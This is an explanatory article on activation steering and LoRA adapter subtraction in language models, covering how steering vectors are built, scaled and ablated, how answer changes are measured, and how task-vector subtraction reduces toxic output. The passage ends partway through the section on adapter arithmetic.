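# Activation steering and low-rank adapter subtraction: how they change a language model's answers, and why they can fail

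## What is steering, and what counts as changing an answer?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers usually change its answers by rewording the prompt or training it further. Researchers also use two lighter methods. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal computations while it produces an answer. In adapter subtraction, they train a small change to the model's stored parameters, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, on examples of some behaviour, then subtract that change from the parameters to move them away from what the adapter learned. People use both methods to control a model, for instance to make it more truthful or less flattering, and to test which internal quantities its answers depend on.

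Both methods need access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

### One question on its way through a model

One test question in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) asks the model to choose between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the natural next text is A or B. The model is Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

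A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. These vectors pass through the 32 layers in order. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how the dollar amounts can affect the vector at the final bracket. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Both use weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers set during training. These numbers make up nearly all of the model's 7 billion parameters.

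Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The resulting running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. They studied toy models of at most two layers, but the additive structure is standard in transformers, which include nearly all current language models. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. Steering relies on the additive structure. A vector that a researcher adds halfway through the model enters the sum just as a layer's own output does, and later layers take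 it as input, though they may also cancel it.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit; under sampling, it draws one at random according to the probabilities. For the dollar question, the answer margin is the logit of the model's preferred answer minus the logit of the alternative. *Where Paths Split* (2026) derives that a difference in logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so the margin determines the odds between the two answers. A margin of 0 means even odds, and a margin of 2.0 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent against 12 ignoring all other tokens.

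### Directions and probes

A direction in activation space is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the activation. It need not line up with any single one of the 4,096 entries. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is how far the activation extends in that direction. Much work on steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which links concepts to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version in which the projection approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding the direction changes behaviour accordingly. It describes the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings and lists many counterexamples.

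A linear probe is a common tool for finding such directions. Researchers run the model on labelled texts, record the activations, and fit a linear classifier (the probe) to them without changing the model, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes. The probe's weights form a direction. Projecting an activation onto this direction gives a score, and the probe outputs "yes" if the score is above some threshold and "no" if it is below.

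Its accuracy is the share of fresh examples on the correct side of the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two positive examples score 3 and 1 and two negative examples score 2 and 0, the positive example scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The accuracy on the same scores is 75 percent with a threshold of 0.5 and 50 percent with a threshold of 1.5.

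### Activations and weights

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector (often the average difference between activations with and without some behaviour) and α is the strength. Activations exist only while the model runs, so the researcher's code has to make this change on every pass through the model. Once the code stops, the next answer comes from the original model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, count leaving the model unchanged as an advantage over further training, which can erase earlier skills.

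A LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The model then uses the altered matrix for every token of every prompt until someone removes the adapter. The change in weights affects the answer by changing the activations. Activation steering and adapter subtraction therefore both act on the same pair of logits, and the same measurements can be used for both.

### Four ways to measure a change

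Studies may measure a "changed answer" as a shift in the answer margin, a flipped answer, a change in accuracy over a set of questions, or a change in free text. The same intervention can produce very different results on these measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer margin is 2.0 in favour of the 100 dollars, and that a steering vector towards immediate reward lowers it by 0.4 per unit of strength.

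| Strength | Margin for "100 dollars" | Its probability against "10 dollars" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 88% | 100 dollars |
| 1 | 1.6 | 83% | 100 dollars |
| 3 | 0.8 | 69% | 100 dollars |
| 4 | 0.4 | 60% | 100 dollars |
| 5 | 0.0 | 50% | tie |
| 6 | −0.4 | 40% | 10 dollars |

Steering at any strength below 5 changes the score but not the greedy answer. Sampling would show the effect at lower strengths. At strength 4, "10 dollars" would come up in 40 of 100 draws, compared with 12 without steering.

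Two papers give some theoretical support for the straight line in this example. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a linear relation between steering strength and log-odds, assuming that concepts are nearly perpendicular directions. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) obtains a linear shift of the logits in a simplified model. In real models the relation is linear over a limited range at best, and Braun notes that the effect may level off beyond some strength.

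Tan and colleagues made the margin a standard measure. They take the logit of the answer that matches the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, so the margin starts out negative if the model leans towards the other answer before steering. They record the margin at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a line, whose slope they call "steerability". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this metric, but notes that the slope leaves out the model's preference before steering, which may be strong. This omission matters because, over Tan and colleagues' range, the dollar question would yield a steady slope of 0.4 even though no answer flipped.

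*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) notes that nobody has established how large a shift must be to be meaningful, and uses 0.2 as a rule of thumb. In the dollar example, a strength of 0.5 reaches that threshold, lowering the probability of the preferred answer from 88 to 86 percent.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a study of how numerical rounding alters outputs, gives an exact condition for a flip under any disturbance of the logits. The top token changes if and only if some other token gains on it by more than the original gap between their logits. That other token can be any in the vocabulary, so a strong intervention may bring up a word that is neither A nor B, even while the margin between A and B still looks orderly.

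Accuracy changes only when answers flip, and flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an intervention lowers the margin by 0.6 on each of 100 questions, and the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 6. About ten answers flip. If six of them go from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, although all 100 margins have moved. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a similar result from steering an open Qwen model on moral judgements. On examples where the correct verdict was "permissible", one direction moved the logit difference by 2.24 on average, a large and statistically clear effect. Overall accuracy rose from 61.3 to 65.0 percent. The category that gained most rose from 18.3 to 31.7 percent, but this was a change from 11 to 19 correct answers out of 60, so the evidence for a gain in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for a shift in scores.

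Free text has no single margin. Each token the model generates becomes input for the next, so one early flip can change everything after it. A person or program then has to judge the result, and that judgment can be badly wrong. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting formatting instructions and scored the outputs with an automatic checker. One setting had a raw score of 0.276, even though 98.3 percent of its outputs were repetition loops. High steering strengths often damage fluency, and a checker that looks only for the target feature can find it in broken text.

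### Why an intervention is causal evidence and a probe is not

*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) distinguishes whether a property such as grammatical number is present in a model's representations from whether the model uses it. An ordinary probe tests only whether the property is present. Researchers fit the probe to recorded activations, and it plays no part in producing the answer, so it would score just as well if every later layer ignored the direction it found. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, since researchers can train them successfully on activations that have no causal link to the output.

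An intervention edits one activation and keeps the prompt and the weights the same. The model computes its logits from the prompt, weights and activations by fixed arithmetic, so any difference in the logits comes from the edit, apart from rounding. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a probe finds what looks like the plural in the model's representation of the word "these". We can edit that representation to the singular and check whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as the next word. If it does, the model uses the representation. Researchers ran the same kind of test on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. They edited the board position that a probe had read from its activations, and the predicted moves changed as expected.

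In practice, the two kinds of evidence can favor different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a family of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction with the best AUROC was not the one that steered best.

Causal evidence shows that adding a vector changed the output, but a random vector might have done the same. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) therefore includes a control that repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal size. Between strengths −5 and +5, the learned direction changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points on 617 held-out questions, while the random direction changed it by −0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero. Barez and colleagues also caution that successful steering is evidence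 of causal influence but does not explain the mechanism.

### What a null effect is

A null effect is an intervention result that we cannot distinguish from no change in the measured behaviour. Whether an effect is null therefore depends on what is measured. In the dollar example, the intervention at strength 3 has a null effect on the greedy answer but a large effect on the margin.

"No change at all" means that the outputs, down to the logits, are the same with and without the intervention. The likely causes are a fault in the code, a negligible strength, or later layers that cancel what the researcher added. "No change in the intended behaviour" means that the outputs change, but not in the way the researcher wanted. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an example from an attempt to make a model answer correctly more often. The author first checked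 that the intervention worked. Zero strength reproduced the normal output exactly, and the effect grew with strength, reached the output and lasted about 32 tokens. The author then tried seven ways of choosing the direction, including a probe's weights and the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way. The evaluations were small, so a modest benefit is still possible, but the results rule out the explanation that nothing reached the model.

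A study has to measure something besides its target to tell these cases apart. Sadeghi and Becker run the model on neutral sentences with and without steering and compute how far the next-token probabilities diverge. A value of zero means that steering did not change those probabilities. If they clearly diverge but the target measure stays flat, this suggests that the direction disturbs the model without changing the target behaviour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats a direction as one the model really uses if steering along it changes the target concept in the output and leaves separable concepts unchanged.

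A report of no effect should also state how large an effect the data could have missed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction from which a linear map perfectly recovered whether a statement was true. The researchers added this direction at four doses, none above 8.6 percent of the typical length of an activation, in trials where the model faced a rival. In one reward-trained version of the model, the share of truthful answers was 0 out of 1,000 at every dose, which limits any effect on that share to 0.3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. This limit is more informative than "no effect", but it doesn't apply to changes in the margins. A thousand questions like the one about the dollars, each with a margin of 2.0, would also show zero flips at strength 4, even though steering had removed four fifths of every margin.

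## How is a steering vector built and applied?

Steering with h + αv requires choosing the vector v, a layer, the tokens to change and the strength α. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed contrastive activation addition (CAA), a procedure that many later studies reuse. They tested it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

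### CAA step by step

CAA starts from a set of questions with two possible answers, such as the choice between 100 dollars after a week (A) and 10 dollars right now (B). Each question yields two prompts that are identical except for the answer letter at the end. If the target behaviour is a preference for immediate reward, one prompt ends with B and the other with A. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activation at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. The model generates nothing at this stage. The steering vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

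v = (1/N) × Σ [activation with the target answer − activation with the other answer]

Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so most of its contribution to the activation cancels. The letter's contribution doesn't cancel within a pair, and Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by whether the answer was A or B. It averages out across pairs only if the target answer is A about as often as B. If the target answer were always B, v would partly be a vector for writing "B".

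Here is the calculation for three pairs, with invented activations of two numbers instead of 4,096:

| Pair | With the target answer | With the other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) | (−1, 0) |

The mean difference is v = (2, 1), which has a length of 2.2. Without the third pair, which points the other way, v would be (3.5, 1.5), with a length of 3.8. Disagreement between pairs therefore shortens the vector, but the formula returns a vector however badly they disagree. One way to check for disagreement is to compute the cosine similarity between each difference and v, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here the similarities are 0.98, 0.99 and −0.89. Braun found on 36 sets of two-option questions that steering was more reliable where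 these similarities were higher.

To steer the model, the researcher adds αv to the activation at the chosen layer for every token after the prompt. An activation of (1, 3) becomes (3, 4) at α = 1 and (5, 5) at α = 2. At α = −1 it becomes (−1, 2), which pushes the model away from the behaviour. The vector comes from a single answer letter, so adding it throughout a written answer assumes that the same direction matters in running text. Panickssery and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions and also found effects. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer to build the vector.

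### Other sources of a direction

A steering vector can be built from a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Their code pads the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens, takes the difference at each position, multiplies it by a coefficient and adds the result at a chosen position in the user's prompt. With only one pair, accidental differences between the prompts are not averaged out, so v contains them too. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise and noted that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours.

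Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used linear probes to decide where to steer. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. They trained one probe per head to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe reached 83.3 percent accuracy, while many were close to chance. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their main setting), shifting each head's output by α standard deviations along a direction for truthfulness.

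For that direction, they compared the probe's weights with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. They scored the results by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. LLaMA 7B scored 30.5 percent without steering, 31.2 with a random direction, 34.8 with the probe's weights and 42.3 with the mean difference, with each direction at its best strength. The probe was useful for choosing heads, but the mean difference was the better direction to steer along. A probe's weights point in the direction that best separates two groups, which can differ from the direction between the groups' averages.

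*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also describes representation engineering. Like the methods above, it starts from differences between activations, but it uses their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, instead of their mean.

Function vectors come from in-context examples. A prompt might list "hot: cold, big: small" and end with "tall:", so that the model has to infer the task (here, antonyms) from the examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector for such a task in three steps:

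1. They ran the model on many prompts for the task and recorded each attention head's average output at the last token.
2. They ran it on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show a consistent task. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
3. They averaged this effect over tasks, selected the heads with the largest values and summed those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

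In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of the 448 heads. Adding the sum at the last token of a prompt without examples raised the model's average success rate across six tasks from about 5% to over 50%. This method selects heads by their effect on the answer, whereas Li and colleagues select them by how well a probe can read them. It also doesn't subtract an opposite behaviour. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes function vectors from a variant that takes the vector directly from the residual stream, without selecting heads.

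Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide directions without labelled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives the equations. An encoder maps an activation h to z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and z has many more entries than h. A decoder then reconstructs h as ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature.

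*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds such a row, scaled to length 1, at every token. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead clamps a feature, which means setting its entry in z to a chosen value. The size of the change then depends on how active the feature already was.

Choosing the feature is the hard part, because a feature that is active on texts about a topic may have little effect when a researcher steers with it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features steer much better when their associated tokens reflect how they change generated text, rather than only which texts activate them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by the coefficient linking their scores to the outcome, and found that steering had an effect of the opposite sign in 21 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the setting.

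### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Researchers can also train v directly. They start it at zero, freeze the rest of the model and adjust v until the outputs improve. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, an automatic checker marked them, and training adjusted the vector to make solutions with above-average marks more likely. Earlier work had shown that training one vector per layer could match training the full model. Sinii and colleagues also trained vectors at one layer at a time to see what each layer could contribute.

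At most layers, a single vector improved accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, though none matched vectors at all layers when the model sampled its answers. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector closed more than half the gap between the original model and full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it acts directly on the logits. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the solution. Starting the original model's answer with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped less. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" by hand worked better than the vector, perhaps because a constant vector keeps disturbing later tokens, where it is no longer useful.

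The vector one layer earlier worked differently. To trace its effect, the researchers added it at different points inside the final layer. When they added it after attention, so that it reached only the MLP and the logits, it kept more than half of its gain in Qwen and about 70 percent in Llama. In Qwen, it raised the probability of words such as "calculations" and of symbols that begin a line of code.

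Sinii and colleagues also found that the change an early vector caused in later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there, so the early vector does not simply turn into the later ones as it passes through the model. Vectors often kept part of their benefit in a related model, but not always. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 family, vectors from the base model gave the instruction-tuned model 94 percent of the gain it got from its own vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter family, vectors from the mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model worse.

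These results show that an optimised vector can raise a score in a simple way, such as by producing a better first word. They cover only mathematics in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so a vector trained for another goal might work through other parts of the model.

### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Adding a negative vector is one way to suppress a behaviour. Directional ablation is another. It removes the activation's component along the direction, whatever its size. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets out both methods. If v̂ is v scaled to length 1, the formula for ablation is

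h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂

where h · v̂ is the projection of h onto v̂. There is no strength to choose. The table compares ablation with subtracting v = (2, 1) once, for four activations.

| Activation | Component along v | After ablation | After subtracting v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 3v | (−1, 2) | (3, 4) |
| (1, 3) | v | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | none | (−1, 2) | (−3, 1) |
| (−3, 1) | −v | (−1, 2) | (−5, 0) |

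Subtraction removes the same amount from every activation. It leaves two thirds of the component in the first activation and gives the third activation, which had none, a negative component. Ablation leaves the third activation unchanged and turns all four into the same vector, so later layers can no longer use the direction to distinguish them. In the last row, ablation adds v because the component was negative.

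Adding a vector tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used ablation to test a type of response it calls derailing. The researchers estimated the direction at layer 40 but removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can add it back into the residual stream. Derailed responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, so much of the behaviour depended on the direction, but not all of it. Ablation is a fixed linear operation, so researchers can also build it into the model's weights.

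Ablation isn't always precise. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applied it at a single layer to remove one class of content. The model also lost the classes that the researchers wanted to keep, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) became very high. One possible reason is that a projection of zero isn't necessarily neutral. If activations normally have projections between 4 and 6, ablation sets them all to zero, a value that later layers never received in training.

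### Letting the activation set the strength

CAA adds the same αv to every token's activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested whether an instruction in the prompt also affects every token equally. They took responses that a model had written under an instruction, ran them through the model again with and without the instruction, and compared the activations token by token. The instruction strongly changed some tokens' activations and barely affected others. A constant vector therefore changes activations differently from a prompt, even when both produce the same behaviour.

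Their alternative uses a gate, which computes the strength for each token from that token's activation:

h ← h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × v

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. The vector w and the number b determine which activations change, and v determines the direction of the change. With v = (2, 1), w = (1, 0), b = −4 and α = 1, the activation (5, 5) gives a gate value of 1 and becomes (7, 6). The activation (1, 3) gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation stays the same.

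Heyman and Vandeputte train w, b and v together, either to reproduce the activations under the instruction or to make the instructed responses more likely. Training can fail if the gate stays closed on every token, because gradient descent then has nothing to adjust, so they add a penalty whenever the gate values over a response sum to less than 1. On three benchmarks, the gated versions did better than existing steering methods, particularly when the comparison required coherent text. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) use the same formula but train its parameters to predict synthetic advice conversations and stories. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generated these from a written set of ethical principles or, for comparison, from a handbook on careful work.

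### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers usually choose the layer by testing many. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer with α = 1 and α = −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger one. They ran this search on the held-out test questions. Using the same questions to choose the best layer and to measure its effect makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is, although neighbouring layers gave similar results.

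Middle layers often work best. In early layers, the model may not yet have computed the property in question. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations began to separate by behaviour, and not just by answer letter, about a third of the way through the model. In late layers, little computation remains to turn the change into a different answer. Todd and colleagues added their function vectors about a third of the way through and found that the effect fell sharply when they added them in late layers instead. This suggests that the vectors trigger further computation and do not simply favour certain words.

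The best layer also depends on the vector and the target. Turner and colleagues' vector for weddings worked at the first layer of GPT-2 XL and worked best at layer 6, perhaps because a topic needs less processing than a behaviour. The study of trained vectors shows that even the last layer can help if a better first word is enough.

The choice of tokens varies just as much. CAA changes the activations of tokens after the prompt, Turner and colleagues change those of some prompt tokens, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) changes only those of the last prompt token, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Changing a prompt token's activations can still affect the whole answer, because later tokens draw on them through attention. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure that computes a candidate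 vector for every combination of layer and token position. Researchers then pick the candidate with the strongest effect, or choose one using a statistic such as the similarity between candidates.

### Strength, angle and length

Values of α from different papers are not comparable. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations and used 15 in their main setting. Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 or 2 in CAA, where the unit is the length of v. That length depends on the data, so in the worked example α = 1 moves an activation by 2.2 with all three pairs and by 3.8 without the third. Lowet and Kurzeja point out that trained vectors have a natural scale because they are trained at α = 1. A mean-difference vector has no natural scale, and the one they tested worked best at α = 0.3.

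Even within one model, the same α affects tokens differently. Suppose s is a direction of length 1 and h has length r and cosine similarity c with s. After adding αs, the cosine similarity is

(rc + α) / √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

and the square root in the denominator is the new length. If h is perpendicular to s and has length 10, then α = 10 raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71 and the length to 14.1. If h has length 20, the same α raises the cosine only to 0.45. Such differences occur in practice. In a Qwen model, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* measured average lengths of 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for generated ones. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 would lengthen the first by 18 percent and the second by about 55 percent.

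A large α damages text because each layer normalises the residual stream to a standard scale before its attention and MLP parts process it. When the steering vector is large, this scaling shrinks the rest of the activation, including information about the sentence's subject and grammar. For example, if the added vector is three times as long as a perpendicular activation, scaling their sum to length 1 leaves a steering component of 0.95 and an original component of 0.32. The code adds the vector again at the next token, and the model also has to continue from any odd word it has already produced. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths because both human readers and GPT-4 judged the text to be worse at higher strengths.

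Stronger steering can also miss its goal even when the text stays readable. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the combined score for truthful and informative answers first rose with α and then fell, because a strongly steered model can reply "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* uses a simplified model to describe a more useful range of strengths, where the probabilities of off-target words start to fall while those of target words are still rising.

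Changing α can change both the angle and the length (norm) of an activation, and Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the two separately in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. In seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, they found that the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity lies in the angle. Linear probes worked almost equally well on the original activations and on activations scaled to length 1, while probes that received only the length stayed near chance.

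They then compared six ways of steering. In the table, γ is a target cosine similarity, and u is the part of h perpendicular to s, scaled to length 1.

| Method | New activation | Length | Cosine similarity with s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition (CAA) | h + αs | changes | varies by token |
| Addition, then rescaling | r(h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖ | stays r | varies by token |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α set for each token | changes | γ |
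| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²)u) | stays r | γ |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | h turned towards s | stays r | varies by token |
| Spherical steering with scaling | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u) | becomes βr | γ |

Matched addition and spherical steering produce the same angle and differ only in length. At high γ, spherical steering gave much higher perplexity than matched addition and lost more general knowledge. Letting the length grow by 20 percent (β = 1.2) at γ = 0.7 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the measures of the target behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

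Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that fixing the activation's length leaves too little room for other information, and the formulas fit this idea. For an activation initially perpendicular to s, spherical steering at γ = 0.7 shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to s to 71 percent of its original size, and setting β = 1.2 raises that to 86 percent. Matched addition leaves that part unchanged and makes the whole activation 40 percent longer.

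In another comparison, plain addition and addition with rescaling behaved almost alike, even though they too differ only in length. The effect of length therefore seems to depend on how the angles vary across tokens. The study used a single layer in each model, three quarters of the way through, and tested no β above 1.2, so it gives no rule for choosing the length in a new model. Researchers still have to try several strengths and measure fluency alongside the target behaviour.

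## How does subtracting a low-rank adapter work?

Adapter subtraction builds on fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of some behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new behaviour produces another full-sized copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them.

Take a weight matrix W that turns an input x of k numbers into an output of d numbers. With a LoRA adapter it becomes

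W + sBA

where A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and s is a fixed scale. The product BA is the same size as W, but the rank r is small, so A and B contain few numbers. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries. With r = 8, A and B have 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu, Shen and colleagues used r = 4 on two kinds of attention matrix, and the file for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

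The matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, one per row, and B uses them as weights to sum its r columns. An adapter of rank r can therefore write in at most r independent directions, and any part of the input orthogonal to all of A's rows has no effect on its output. Hu, Shen and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning needs only a few directions. In GPT-3, a rank of 1 or 2 could be enough, even where the full rank was 12,288.

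Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. The scale s is a constant divided by r. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning this constant has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate. A and B adjust to s during training, so s alone is a poor measure of how strongly an adapter affects the model. The formulas below treat s as part of B.

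### Task vectors

Subtracting a trained change comes from full fine-tuning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro et al., 2022) defines a task vector τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the starting weights, entry by entry. Editing a model with weights θ means adding a multiple of this vector, which gives θ + ατ. If θ is the starting weights, α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative α moves the weights the other way. A LoRA adapter is already a task vector, because BA is the difference between the adapted matrix and the original one.

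"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tested subtraction on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. CLIP models were fine-tuned on eight classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, and the weight change from each task, called a task vector, was subtracted from the original model. In the largest model, average accuracy on the subtracted tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. Random vectors of the same size in every layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9 percent, but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 percent. The ImageNet loss was therefore about what any change of that size would cause, while most of the loss on the target tasks depended on the task vector's direction.

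Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion parameters, on highly toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. Among 1,000 generated texts, the share that a classifier rated as toxic fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Using a random vector instead changed neither number. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the toxic comments badly, brought the toxic share to zero but raised perplexity above 10 billion, so the model could no longer produce coherent text.

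Other skills may survive subtraction because task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues found this in CLIP, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks, such as those that involve reading digits. Consistent with this, *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods that make language models forget, reports that subtraction works in theory when the task to forget is irrelevant to the tasks the model should keep or contradicts them.

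### Why only one of the two matrices changes sign

A researcher negates a task vector by multiplying every entry by −1. Negating both A and B leaves their product unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA, so only one of the two matrices must change sign.

A rank-1 adapter could have A = [1 0] and B = [0; 2], where the semicolon separates the two rows of B. A selects the first number of the input, and B puts twice that number in the second position of the output. For the input (1, 0), A gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and B turns this into (0, 2).

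| Matrices | Added for input (1, 0) | Added for input (3, 5) | Added for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 0) |
| A and −B | (0, −2) | (0, −6) | (0, 0) |
| −A and B | (0, −2) | (0, −6) | (0, 0) |
| −A and −B | (0, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 0) |

A maps the input (0, 1) to zero, so adding or subtracting the adapter makes no difference for that input. Scaling the adapter requires the same care, because halving both A and B leaves a quarter of its effect (0.5 × 0.5).

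Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out this rule in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* and also tested breaking it. When they flipped the signs of both matrices in an adapter trained on toxic text, they got the same scores as with the original adapter, with 34.3 percent of texts rated toxic.

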